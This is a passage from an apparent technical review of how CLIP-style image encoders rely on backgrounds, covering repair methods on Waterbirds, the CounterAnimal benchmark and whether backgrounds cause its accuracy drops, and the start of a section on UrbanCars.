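None of these studies reports DINOv2's accuracy on Waterbirds, so they can't show whether CLIP is more prone to this shortcut than an encoder trained without captions. Zaazou and Thomas include DINOv2 only when comparing how embeddings combine objects and backgrounds. When they fine-tuned whole encoders on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% for CLIP and 70.3% for SigLIP 2. Alavi's ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 74.1% after ordinary training. The comparison is rough because the training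 recipes differ, but it gives no sign that pretraining on far more images made the fine-tuned network less dependent on the background.

### Repairs that remove a direction described in words

RoboShot uses the text encoder to find the part of an image embedding that describes the background. A language model proposes pairs of harmful and helpful concepts. For Waterbirds, a harmful pair is "water background" and "land background", and a helpful pair is "waterbird" and "landbird". The difference between the text embeddings of a harmful pair, scaled to length 1, is a direction h. RoboShot subtracts the part of the image embedding u that lies along it:

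$$u' = u-(u\cdot h)\,h$$

It then strengthens the part that lies along the helpful direction.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for the bird and one for the scenery. The duck on the path is (0.6, −0.8), the waterbird prompt is (0.6, 0.8) and the landbird prompt is (−0.6, −0.8). The duck's similarity is −0.28 to the waterbird prompt and +0.28 to the landbird prompt, so it gets the wrong label. If h is (0, 1), the subtraction turns the duck into (0.6, 0), which is closer to the waterbird prompt. But if the phrase "water background" is also associated with waterbirds, h might be (0.6, 0.8), the same as the waterbird prompt. The subtraction then leaves the duck equally similar to both prompts, because it removes the information about the bird along with the scenery.

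Such an overlap could explain why RoboShot helps some encoders and harms others. Ye and colleagues found that RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 48.1% on CLIP ViT-L/14 but lowered it from 41.0% to 27.6% on CLIP ResNet-50 and from 50.0% to 38.3% on ALIGN. Zaazou and Thomas found small gains, to 58.0% for CLIP and 54.8% for SigLIP 2.

Other methods apply the subtraction only to the text embeddings of the class prompts. Wu and Cai report that this raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP ViT-L/14 from 45.3% to 61.4%, and that a calibrated version raised it to 68.8%. Mentioning the background in the prompt, as in "a waterbird on a land background", is less reliable. It raised worst-group accuracy on CLIP ResNet-50 from 36.6% to 55.9% in Zhang and Ré's tests but lowered it from 54.2% to 46.4% in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

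All these methods need the name of the spurious attribute. RoboShot can get it from a language model, but then the repair depends on whether the language model names the right attribute. The attribute must also be describable in a short phrase and well represented by the text encoder. Researchers already know that the background is the spurious attribute in Waterbirds, so a good score there is weak evidence of how these methods would do with a shortcut nobody has identified.

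### A repair that edits each image

SegDebias changes the picture before CLIP classifies it. The user names the target, here "bird". A detection model, Grounding DINO, draws a box around the bird, and a segmentation model finds its exact outline. SegDebias then makes small changes δ to the rest of the picture until the background alone is equally similar to every class prompt. With b for the picture without the bird, the changes minimise

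$$\sum_{i<j}\Big[\cos\big(\phi_I(b+\delta),\phi_T(t_i)\big)-\cos\big(\phi_I(b+\delta),\phi_T(t_j)\big)\Big]^2$$

In the picture of the duck on the path, the forest might start with a similarity of 0.21 to the landbird prompt and 0.18 to the waterbird prompt. SegDebias adjusts the forest until the two similarities differ by less than 0.001, then puts the duck back and classifies the whole picture.

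Wu and Cai first checked that the background had the influence they wanted to remove. Across 1,500 images, class preferences based on the background alone were positively correlated with those based on the whole image. With SegDebias, worst-group accuracy on CLIP ViT-L/14 rose from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 88.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose less on ViT-B/16 (25.8% to 36.4%) and ViT-B/32 (41.5% to 50.2%), and average accuracy fell by 5 and 8 points respectively.

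One of their control experiments suggests that the background is not the only reason for CLIP's low scores. When they showed CLIP ViT-L/14 only the bird, worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points, but only to 56.5%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the unnatural look of a cut-out bird. Others probably come from the prompts, the wrong species labels or the difficulty of recognising a "waterbird" by its body.

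SegDebias needs the name of the object and a segmentation model that can find it, but it doesn't need the name of the shortcut. It could therefore work against an unknown shortcut elsewhere in the picture, such as a feeder next to the bird. It doesn't change the bird's pixels, so it can't remove a shortcut that lies within the bird's outline or one that covers the whole image, such as a colour tint.

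### Repairs that train a small layer on frozen embeddings

Last-layer retraining (deep feature reweighting, or DFR) keeps the encoder fixed and trains a new linear classifier on data with equal numbers from each group. Zaazou and Thomas used half the Waterbirds validation set to choose the settings. They drew ten random group-balanced subsets from the other half, trained a classifier on each and averaged the classifiers. Half the validation set contains only about 65 waterbirds on land, so each classifier learned from at most about 260 images. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 61.6% to 91.3% for CLIP and from 67.4% to 92.2% for SigLIP 2.

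The frozen embeddings must therefore contain enough information to tell the birds apart on either background. The ordinary probe fails because using the background as well as the bird lowers its training loss. But a classifier can score high after DFR and still use the background, as Alavi's replacement test showed for an ImageNet network.

DFR depends on correct group labels. Zhang and Ré tried it without them, treating the images that zero-shot CLIP got wrong as one group and the rest as another. On CLIP ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 51.9% or 65.9%, depending on how they balanced the groups, no better than an ordinary probe's 65.9%. With true group labels, Zhu and colleagues got 89.7% from the same encoder. DFR therefore requires someone to know the shortcut and label it in a few hundred images.

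**Contrastive adapters.** Zhang and Ré designed their own method for cases where the training images have class labels but no group labels. An adapter is a small two-layer network that takes a frozen embedding and produces a new one. To train it, they start from an image that zero-shot CLIP gets wrong, such as the duck on the path. They pull its new embedding z towards those of P images of the same class that CLIP gets right, which are mostly ducks on water, and push it away from the most similar images of the other class, which are mostly landbirds in forests:

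$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\log\frac{\exp(z\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\exp(z\cdot z_p/\tau)+\sum_{m}\exp(z\cdot z_m/\tau)}$$

Here z_p are the embeddings of the same class and z_m are those of the other class. A second term keeps each embedding close to the text prompt for its class. To pull the duck toward the other waterbirds and push it away from the landbirds, training has to reduce the weight given to the forest, which the duck shares with the landbirds.

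In 2022, training an adapter with a contrastive loss on images selected by CLIP's errors raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6% to 83.7% on CLIP ResNet-50 and from 25.7% to 86.9% on ViT-L/14. An adapter with ordinary training reached 60.8% and 78.4%, respectively. On ResNet-50, the contrastive loss with randomly chosen images gave 75.2%, so selecting the images by CLIP's errors added 8.5 points. With 100 training images, only one of them a waterbird on land, the method was still 20.8 points better than zero-shot classification.

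**Project-Probe-Aggregate.** CLIP's errors are an imprecise guide to the rare groups, since CLIP also makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the background. Zhu and colleagues therefore train a classifier that is deliberately bad at recognising birds. If the rows of Z are the text embeddings of the class names, the matrix

$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

removes from an image embedding everything that lies along them. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has lost much of the information about the bird and relies more on the scenery. It will probably label the duck on the path a landbird. This error puts the duck in the pseudo-group "waterbird, misclassified". The two classes and the two outcomes make four pseudo-groups.

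This procedure found 45 of the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set (80.4%), and 44.3% of the images it flagged were waterbirds on land. Using zero-shot errors, as contrastive adapters do, found 26 of the 56, and only 15.6% of the flagged images were waterbirds on land.

The next step trains a linear classifier on the original embeddings to predict the pseudo-group. During training, it adds τ·ln β to the score of each pseudo-group, where β is the pseudo-group's share of the training images and τ is a constant close to 1. With τ = 1, this lowers the score of a pseudo-group with 70% of the images by 0.4 and the score of one with 2% by 3.9. To predict the rare pseudo-group correctly, the classifier therefore has to learn a much higher score for it. The adjustment is removed at test time, so the rare pseudo-group keeps this higher score. Finally, the method adds up the weights of the two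 pseudo-groups in each class, which gives an ordinary two-class classifier.

Worst-group accuracy was 84.3% on CLIP ResNet-50 and 87.2% on ViT-L/14, close to the results of contrastive adapters. On ResNet-50, it fell to 54.4% without the handicap but only to 81.6% without the projection. Replacing the inferred groups with true group labels raised it by just 2.5 points, to 86.8%.

Contrastive adapters and Project-Probe-Aggregate train on class labels without group labels. But both were tuned for worst-group accuracy using group labels in the validation set, so somebody still had to know the shortcut. Zhu and colleagues also tested Project-Probe-Aggregate on BAR, a dataset of human actions that has no validation set, and kept the last version of the classifier. On ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 54.9% for an ordinary probe and 74.4% for zero-shot CLIP. For an unknown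 shortcut, this result is probably a more realistic guide than the 84.3% on Waterbirds. Both methods also need some training images that break the link between class and shortcut, because they work by giving those images more weight.

### A repair that retrains the encoder

Background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP) changes the encoder before anyone trains a classifier on it. Zaazou and Thomas cut about 5,000 birds out of CUB photographs, using none of the photographs in the Waterbirds validation and test sets. They then trained the encoder in two phases.

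The first phase computes a target embedding, or anchor, for each bird. It pastes the bird x onto K = 10 random backgrounds b_k, embeds the pictures with a frozen copy of the encoder φ*, and averages the results:

$$\bar z=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi^{*}(x\oplus b_k),\qquad a=\frac{\bar z}{\lVert\bar z\rVert}$$

The sign ⊕ stands for pasting. CLIP's embedding of a picture is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. If the ten pictures show the same duck in different scenes, such as an attic, a glacier and a classroom, the duck's part is the same in all ten. Averaging the embeddings therefore preserves that part and largely cancels out the differences between the scenes. The variance that remains from those differences falls in proportion to 1/K.

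In the second phase, the encoder φ learns to give the duck the same embedding wherever it is. The training pastes each bird onto new random backgrounds b_m and minimises the distance to the bird's anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}=1-\cos\big(\phi(x\oplus b_m),\,a\big)$$

The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a linear probe on Waterbirds. As a control, they trained another copy of the encoder on the same pasted pictures in the ordinary way, to predict "waterbird" or "landbird". The table shows worst-group accuracy when 95% or 100% of the probe's training images had a background that matched the bird.

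| Encoder | Pre-training on pasted birds | 95% matching | 100% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| CLIP | Ordinary (control) | 82.7% | 71.4% |
| CLIP | BAP | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | None | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2 | Ordinary (control) | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| SigLIP 2 | BAP | 93.2% | 92.7% |

BAP kept worst-group accuracy above 90% even when the probe's training and validation data contained no minority images. DFR can't be used in this situation because it has no minority images to balance. The gains were smaller without a probe. Zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose to 72.1% for CLIP but only to 59.1% for SigLIP 2.

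However, only the probe was trained without counterexamples. The encoder's pre-training data included thousands of waterbirds on random backgrounds, many of them on land. BAP therefore shows that artificial counterexamples can replace natural ones, not that an encoder can overcome a perfect correlation without any. BAP's advantage over the control also depends on the encoder's original weights. In the test with four CLIP checkpoints, the control's worst-group accuracy ranged from 63.6% to 87.4%, while BAP's stayed between 91.1% and 92.2%. With OpenAI's weights, the difference was less than four points, which is within the variation between runs.

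Zaazou and Thomas also replaced the anchors with two random vectors at right angles to each other, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on natural photographs from CounterAnimal it was 11.7% for bulbuls and bramblings and 7.1% for ptarmigans and prairie chickens. With the original anchors, the repaired encoders scored more than 10 points higher on such photographs than the unrepaired ones.

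The researchers conclude that pulling many pictures to one point is enough to suppress the background, while the anchors preserve the rest of what the encoder has learned. They attribute the collapse to forgetting, but forgetting alone can't explain it. Average accuracy on the two pairs was 23.1% and 14.7%, whereas a classifier that could no longer tell the birds apart would be right about half the time. The probes had probably learned to classify by background, which always matched the species in their training photographs.

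The random-anchor result also casts doubt on the benchmark. BAP builds its training pictures from CUB and Places, the same two collections used to make Waterbirds, so Zaazou and Thomas themselves describe Waterbirds as in-distribution. An encoder can evidently score above 90% on Waterbirds and still be useless on real photographs of birds.

BAP needs object outlines, but it doesn't need group labels or knowledge of which backgrounds are misleading. The outlines can be rough. With CLIP and a training set in which every background matched the bird type, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% with exact outlines, 89.9% with overly wide ones and 82.5% with plain rectangles. The repair should therefore also work for unknown background shortcuts, but not for a shortcut that is part of the object, such as a person's gender in the CelebA hair-colour task.

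The repaired encoder also loses most of its ability to recognise scenes. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 93% to 0% on classrooms, from 81% to 1% on oceans and from 79% to 5% on rainforests. Anyone who uses habitat as evidence, as birdwatchers do, would still need the original encoder. Users have to keep the repaired encoder frozen, because fine-tuning it on the Waterbirds training set brought the shortcut back.

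## CounterAnimal: natural photographs on which CLIP fails, and whether the background is the cause

Unlike Waterbirds, CounterAnimal tests models on unedited wildlife photographs and gives them 1,000 possible answers instead of two. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to measure how much CLIP depends on backgrounds. But in natural photographs the animal's appearance often varies with the background, and researchers disagree about how many of CLIP's errors on these photographs are caused by the background.

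### Why the older tests seemed unfit for CLIP

CLIP's reputation for robustness came largely from tests on variants of ImageNet, which contain harder or unusual pictures of the same classes. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers designed most of these sets around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models. ImageNet-A, for example, contains photographs that an ImageNet-trained network misclassified. A model trained on web images may have other weaknesses that such a set would miss. CLIP's training data may also include some of the test images, so it may score well without being able to handle unfamiliar ones.

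### How the photographs became a test set

Wang and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife observations, for animals among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each animal, they collected the latest 300 to 800 photographs.
2. They removed photographs with a wrong label, damaged pixels or more than one kind of object, and those in which the animal was mostly hidden or too small.
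3. They labelled the remaining backgrounds by hand, using 14 types such as water, snow, grass, sky, rock and road. They left out photographs whose background was hard to label.
4. They classified the photographs zero-shot with one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images. They kept the classes in which its accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. In each class, the background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

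CounterAnimal has 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The table shows four of the classes, with the accuracy of the CLIP model that Wang and colleagues used for the selection.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.62% | Grass | 70.91% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.76% | Tree | 41.84% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.70% | Sky | 55.45% |
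| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.92% | Hand | 17.02% |

A model's score is its average drop over the 45 classes:

$$\text{drop}=\frac{1}{45}\sum_{c=1}^{45}\big(\mathrm{acc}_c^{\text{easy}}-\mathrm{acc}_c^{\text{hard}}\big)$$

Every class counts equally, however many photographs it has.

A threshold of 5% is low for classes that average 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. If a model's true accuracy were 60% on both backgrounds, the standard error of the measured difference would be about 5.8 points. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes a large difference by chance even more likely. But chance can't explain most of the final set, because the accuracy of the model used for selection drops by at least 10 points in every class and by 30 on average.

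### The drops for CLIP and ImageNet models

The next table gives the drops, in percentage points, for CLIP models of increasing size and for two supervised ImageNet models. DataComp and DFN are collections of web images filtered for quality.

| Model | LAION-400M | LAION-2B | OpenAI's data | DataComp | DFN | ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 30.18 | 24.20 | 23.51 | 22.22 | – | 15.48 |
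| ViT-B/16 | 20.94 | 20.00 | 16.52 | 16.12 | 14.42 | 9.99 |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.59 | 15.96 | 15.10 | 9.39 | 10.22 | – |
| ViT-H/14 | – | 12.61 | – | – | 9.42 | – |

Every CLIP model in the table does worse on the hard photographs. The drop is smaller for larger models and for models trained on filtered data. Training on 2 billion LAION images instead of 400 million makes little difference for ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Wang and colleagues conclude that model size and data quality help more than the amount of data, though later work disputes the claim about size. They also prove a theorem about why models can learn backgrounds from contrastive training, and report drops of 8 to 10 points for two early chat models that accept images.

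A supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs drops by 9.99 points, half as much as the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network also trained on ImageNet, drops by 7.65. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the correlations in CounterAnimal, which is surprising because results on the ImageNet variants had suggested the opposite.

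### Whether the comparison is fair

CounterAnimal's selection method puts CLIP at a disadvantage relative to ImageNet models. A photograph is in the hard group because a CLIP model did badly on photographs of that animal against that background. No ImageNet model was used to choose the photographs, so ImageNet models' chance failures could not affect which ones count as hard. ImageNet-A puts ImageNet models at a disadvantage instead, because its photographs are ones that an ImageNet model misclassified.

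Wang and colleagues reply that the drop also appears in CLIP models that took no part in the selection, with different sizes and training data. This reply holds better for some classes than for others. On whiptail lizards, the selecting model's accuracy falls from 61% on bare earth to 4% when the background is a person, and that of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 falls from 68% to 15%. On black storks, the selecting model falls from 78% on grass to 15% in the sky, but OpenAI's model falls only from 78% to 69%, so most of the black stork result is peculiar to the selecting model. On hyenas, OpenAI's model is slightly more accurate on the "hard" background than on the "easy" one.

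The choice of prompt also affected the selection. When Wang and colleagues averaged 80 prompts instead of using only "A photo of …", the accuracy drop of the CLIP model used for selection shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. They concluded that their procedure had overfitted to the prompt more than to that particular model.

But every ImageNet model drops too, so the drop in all CLIP models does not show that the problem is specific to CLIP. AlexNet, a network from 2012, drops by 20.31 points, slightly more than the CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B. All the models would also drop if the hard photographs were simply harder to recognise.

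#### What happens when an ImageNet model chooses the photographs

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the selecting model. They called the new set CounterAnimal-I.

| Model | Drop when CLIP selects | Drop when ImageNet ResNet-50 selects |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.18 | 19.71 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.00 | 16.53 |
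| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.52 | 17.10 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, DataComp | 9.39 | 11.82 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 15.37 | 27.74 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 9.99 | 18.42 |
| ImageNet ConvNeXt-L | 7.65 | 12.67 |

The ranking reverses for the ViT-B/16 models. Wang and colleagues say this confirms that CLIP and ImageNet models learn different spurious correlations, and that the procedure finds the ones learned by the model used to select the photographs. If so, CounterAnimal shows that CLIP has weaknesses that ImageNet models partly lack, but it can't show which family is more robust overall.

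Unexpectedly, apart from the selecting model, CLIP models drop about the same amount on both sets, while the drops of the ImageNet models nearly double on the set selected by an ImageNet model. So photographs chosen by a CLIP model are not especially hard for other CLIP models. The ImageNet models seem to have more weaknesses in common, probably because they all learned from the same photographs. Averaging the two columns gives a rough comparison that favours neither side. For the ViT-B/16 models, the average drop is 18.3 points for CLIP with LAION-2B, 16.8 for OpenAI's CLIP and 14.2 for ImageNet. The ImageNet model is still ahead, but by much less than on CounterAnimal alone.

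#### Familiar classes and overall accuracy

The ImageNet models have another advantage, because all 45 animals are ImageNet classes. These models trained on an average of about 1,300 labelled photographs of each animal, while CLIP learned only from captioned web images. That training helps with photographs that are hard because the animal resembles another species, whatever the background.

This advantage raises the ImageNet models' overall accuracy, which affects the drop. A model that gets almost everything right has a small drop, but so can a model that gets almost everything wrong. The accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on a small part of DataComp falls from 25.91% to 11.65%, a drop of 14.26 points. The same network trained on the full collection drops by 22.22 points, even though it is far more accurate on both halves.

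It is therefore fairer to compare models that do about equally well on the easy photographs.

| CLIP model | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 73.1% | 56.6% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 80.4% | 64.2% | ViT-B/32 | 79.8% | 64.4% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 85.4% | 70.3% | ViT-B/16 | 85.0% | 75.0% |
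| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 89.3% | 79.9% | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

The ImageNet model is about five points better on the hard photographs in one pair, and one to three points better in two others. In the remaining two pairs, the models are practically equal. One CLIP model, a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data with larger input images, drops by 6.56 points, which is less than ConvNeXt-L. On this evidence, the ImageNet models have at most a modest advantage, and the selection may account for some of it.

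### What else changes with the background

None of these comparisons shows that the background causes the drop. Wang and colleagues infer this from the difference between the two groups, and the inference is still common. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image embeddings, uses the easy photographs for training and the hard ones for testing. It also takes the drop to show that CLIP relies partly on the background.

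*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) objects that an animal's appearance often changes along with the background. A bird in the sky is usually in flight, farther from the camera than a bird on the ground, and in a very different pose. Animals in the rare group can also be so well camouflaged that people struggle to find them.

CounterAnimal contains many such pairs. Flamingos are easy in water and hard in the sky, where the viewer sees a stretched-out bird from below. For vultures, the sky is the easy background, perhaps because a soaring vulture has a distinctive outline. Arctic foxes are easy on snow and hard on grass, but their coats are white in winter and mostly brown in summer. Ptarmigans are also easy on snow and hard on grass, and their plumage changes in a similar way. Many of the animals on grass therefore differ from those on snow in their own colour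 as well as in their background.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the hard backgrounds are rarer in web data. They searched LAION-5B, a larger collection of web images, for the animals' names and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest results. The easy background was more common in 36 of the 44 classes they list, the hard background was more common in seven, and one was a tie. Polar bears appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass, which fits the background explanation. Arctic foxes, one of the seven exceptions, appeared 23 times on snow and 26 times on grass, so the rarity of grass probably isn't what makes those photographs hard, though the counts for both animals are small.

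Class names may also matter. The selecting model's largest drop is for the water snake, from 69% in water to 1% on the ground. The word "water" in the prompt probably moves the text embedding closer to pictures of water, as it may in the prompt "waterbird". Even without this effect, the model would have to distinguish a water snake on land from ImageNet's many other snakes.

Zaazou and Thomas reduced one of these problems in their test with bramblings and bulbuls. Bramblings are easy to classify on grass and hard to classify in the sky, and bulbuls are the reverse, so general difficulty can't fully explain why a classifier trained on one pairing of species and background fails when the pairing is swapped. Pose can still explain the failure, since a classifier might learn "flying" instead of "sky". The test also measures a shortcut that a new classifier learns from its training photographs,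 not one that CLIP learned in pretraining.

### Looking for the background in individual errors

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduces Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), a method for finding what caused CLIP's errors. CCI hides one part of a picture at a time from the encoder to estimate how much each part contributes to CLIP's answer.

A ViT-B/16 divides a picture into 14 × 14 = 196 square patches and computes an embedding for each. Every layer uses attention to mix information between the patches. An additional embedding collects information from all the patches and becomes the embedding of the whole image. CCI groups patches with similar embeddings, so one group might cover a bird and another the reeds around it.

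CCI then stops the encoder from using one group of patches. Attention gives each patch a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. CCI sets the scores of the hidden patches to minus infinity in every layer, which makes their weights zero. This avoids covering part of the picture with a grey or black shape, which might itself affect the answer. If s is the image's original similarity to a class prompt and s_k is its similarity with group k hidden, the importance of group k is

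$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Suppose a picture of a bittern among reeds has a similarity of 0.28 to the prompt "bittern". Hiding the bird lowers it to 0.20, hiding the reeds lowers it to 0.26 and hiding the sky changes nothing. The bird then has an importance of 0.8, the reeds 0.2 and the sky 0.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the heat maps by gradually replacing the pixels each map ranked as most important with noise. If a map is right, CLIP's accuracy should fall quickly. On ImageNet, average accuracy during this process was 18% with CCI and 25% with the next best method, so CCI was better at finding the regions that CLIP needed.

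#### Few errors point to the background

The researchers applied CCI to a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. For each error, they computed a heat map for the wrong class CLIP chose and used a segmentation model to outline the animal. They then classified the error as background-driven or foreground-driven depending on where the heat map lay. For the foreground-driven errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the true and predicted classes look alike.

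CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The share of errors driven by the background was nearly the same in both halves, at 6.23% and 7.26%. Most of the other errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar that CLIP labelled a cheetah. In a later workshop version, Agarwal and colleagues define the rate of such confusions as a fraction of foreground-driven errors, and it was 60.4% for CounterAnimal. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the background drove 9.1% of errors, a larger share than on CounterAnimal, which was meant to expose reliance on the background.

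If the two shares are percentages of the errors, background-driven errors occur on 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, which would explain 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. If the shares are percentages of all photographs, background-driven errors would explain 1.0 point. Either way, the background seems to account for less than a tenth of the gap.

This estimate is probably too low, because a background can cause an error without drawing the model towards the wrong class. Suppose that, with the background removed, an image of a bittern has a similarity of 0.25 to "bittern" and 0.26 to "egret". In a photograph with reeds, the reeds add 0.02 to "bittern", and CLIP classifies the bird correctly. Against a tree, the "bittern" score doesn't get this increase, and CLIP predicts "egret". The heat map for "egret" lies on the bird, so the method counts the error as a confusion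 between similar species, even though CLIP would have classified the bird correctly against its usual background.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which CLIP correctly recognises a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. Such cases raise accuracy on the easy photographs, but a count of errors leaves them out. CCI is good evidence that backgrounds seldom mislead CLIP directly on CounterAnimal, but it does not measure how often a familiar background helps.

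### Removing the background

A more direct test is to remove the background and see how much of the gap is left. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a procedure called OCCAM. A segmentation model outlines the objects and regions in a photograph. For each outline, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the picture around what remains and enlarges the crop to the original size. It then chooses one of these pictures to represent the animal, and CLIP classifies that picture.

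With OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The researchers selected the animal by choosing the outline for which CLIP gave the correct label the highest probability. This is useful for diagnosis but impossible in practice, where the correct label is unknown. When they instead chose the outline on which a group of CLIP models was most certain, without using the label, the gap was 8.8 points, so using the label hardly affected the result.

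If the background were the only cause, removing it should have closed the 15-point gap, but it closed only 6.5 points, or 43%. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the background plays a part, but that the hard photographs may also simply be harder, by 8 to 10 points. The 43% reduction is much larger than the tenth estimated from the error counts, as one would expect if familiar backgrounds often help CLIP answer correctly.

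Even the 43% may not be entirely due to the background, because cropping and enlarging also make distant animals bigger, which removes differences in size. On the other hand, a poor outline can cut off part of a camouflaged animal, which would keep the gap larger than it should be. Masks from a weaker segmentation method left a gap of 12.7 points.

Another version of the test used AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that accepts a map of which part of the image to focus on. The gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. But AlphaCLIP still processes the background, so this result is weaker evidence of how much the background matters.

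The remaining 8.5-point drop is close to the total drops of the best ImageNet models, such as 7.65 for ConvNeXt-L and 9.99 for ViT-B/16. The ImageNet models' drops may therefore come mainly from animals that are harder to recognize, while CLIP loses a few more points because of the background. That would support a weaker form of the original conclusion, but confirming it would require running the ImageNet models on the same grey pictures.

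### COVAR: changing one thing at a time

Agarwal and colleagues built a test set, COVAR (for "controlled variants"), to separate the effects that CounterAnimal mixes together. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes, which include animals, vehicles and household objects. They told an image-editing model, Emu2, to change only the background of each photograph, once for each of 20 settings, such as a desert, a railway track and a living room. This gave 33,000 pictures.

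From each of these, they made 11 more: four at smaller sizes, two from new viewpoints, two flipped, one shifted, one cropped and one rotated. The complete set has 396,000 pictures. Because every object appears on every background, no background is more common for one class than for another.

Changing the backgrounds of the original photographs lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.78 points. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

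The editing itself may lower accuracy. An image generator can blur a lizard's scales, change its colour or leave an odd edge around it, even when instructed to leave the animal alone. The researchers checked that their segmentation model outlines objects well in ordinary photographs, with an average overlap of 0.93 with human-made masks, but this doesn't show that Emu2 left the objects unchanged. Such damage would affect small animals with fine markings most, and lizards and slugs are among the classes with the largest drops in accuracy.

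CLIP's errors suggest that editing is only part of the explanation, since blurred or distorted objects alone would not produce answers that fit the scenery so well. On pictures with railway tracks, its most frequent answers included "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". The most frequent answer was "Arabian camel" for desert pictures and "bullfrog" for swamp pictures.

According to CCI, 15.6% of CLIP's errors on the repainted pictures were background-driven, compared with 6.7% on CounterAnimal. CLIP was wrong on 47.8% of the repainted pictures, so background-driven errors affected about 7.5% of them. Most of the 23.78-point drop therefore came from the loss of a helpful background, from editing damage, or from both. Repainting a camel's desert as another desert would help separate the two, because any drop in accuracy there would be due to the editing.

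#### Size and viewpoint

The other changes show how much an animal's appearance can matter. For OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, mirroring the repainted pictures made almost no difference, and cropping them raised accuracy slightly, from 52.2% to 54.8%. Making the objects smaller lowered it to 25.0%, and changing the viewpoint lowered it to 26.1%. In CounterAnimal, both size and viewpoint may change when a bird takes off, so they could produce large differences in accuracy between easy and hard photographs even if the background had no effect. Image generators also made the new viewpoints and the extra scenery around the smaller objects, so flaws in the generated images may exaggerate these effects too.

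Size and background also interact. The share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9% when the object was smaller, but only to 16.8% when the viewpoint was new. CLIP apparently relies more on the background when the object is hard to make out, so distance and background may each account for part of the same error.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models on COVAR, including several versions of SigLIP 2. A CLIP ViT-H/14 trained on DFN data was the most accurate on repainted backgrounds, at 65.2%. A SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 with large input images reached 64.9%, but 20.3% of its errors were background-driven, compared with 15.9% for the CLIP model. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ in how much they rely on the background. All 18 models learned from images paired with text, so the results can't show whether ImageNet models or DINOv2 depend less on the background.

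## UrbanCars: two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one spurious attribute, and CounterAnimal's photographs differ in ways that nobody recorded. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a test set with two controlled spurious attributes. This lets researchers measure how suppressing one shortcut during training affects a model's reliance on the other.

### Composing the pictures

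Each picture shows a car in the centre, a smaller object to its right and a scene behind them. The model has to classify the car as "urban" or "country". Li and colleagues took the cars from Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models), the scenes from Places, and the smaller objects from LVIS (photographs with outlined objects).

| | Urban | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Sedan, coupé, convertible, hatchback | Pickup, van, SUV |
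| Background | Alley, crosswalk, downtown, petrol station, outdoor garage, driveway | Forest road, field road, desert road |
| Second object | Fire hydrant, stop sign, street sign, parking meter, traffic light | Cow, horse, sheep |

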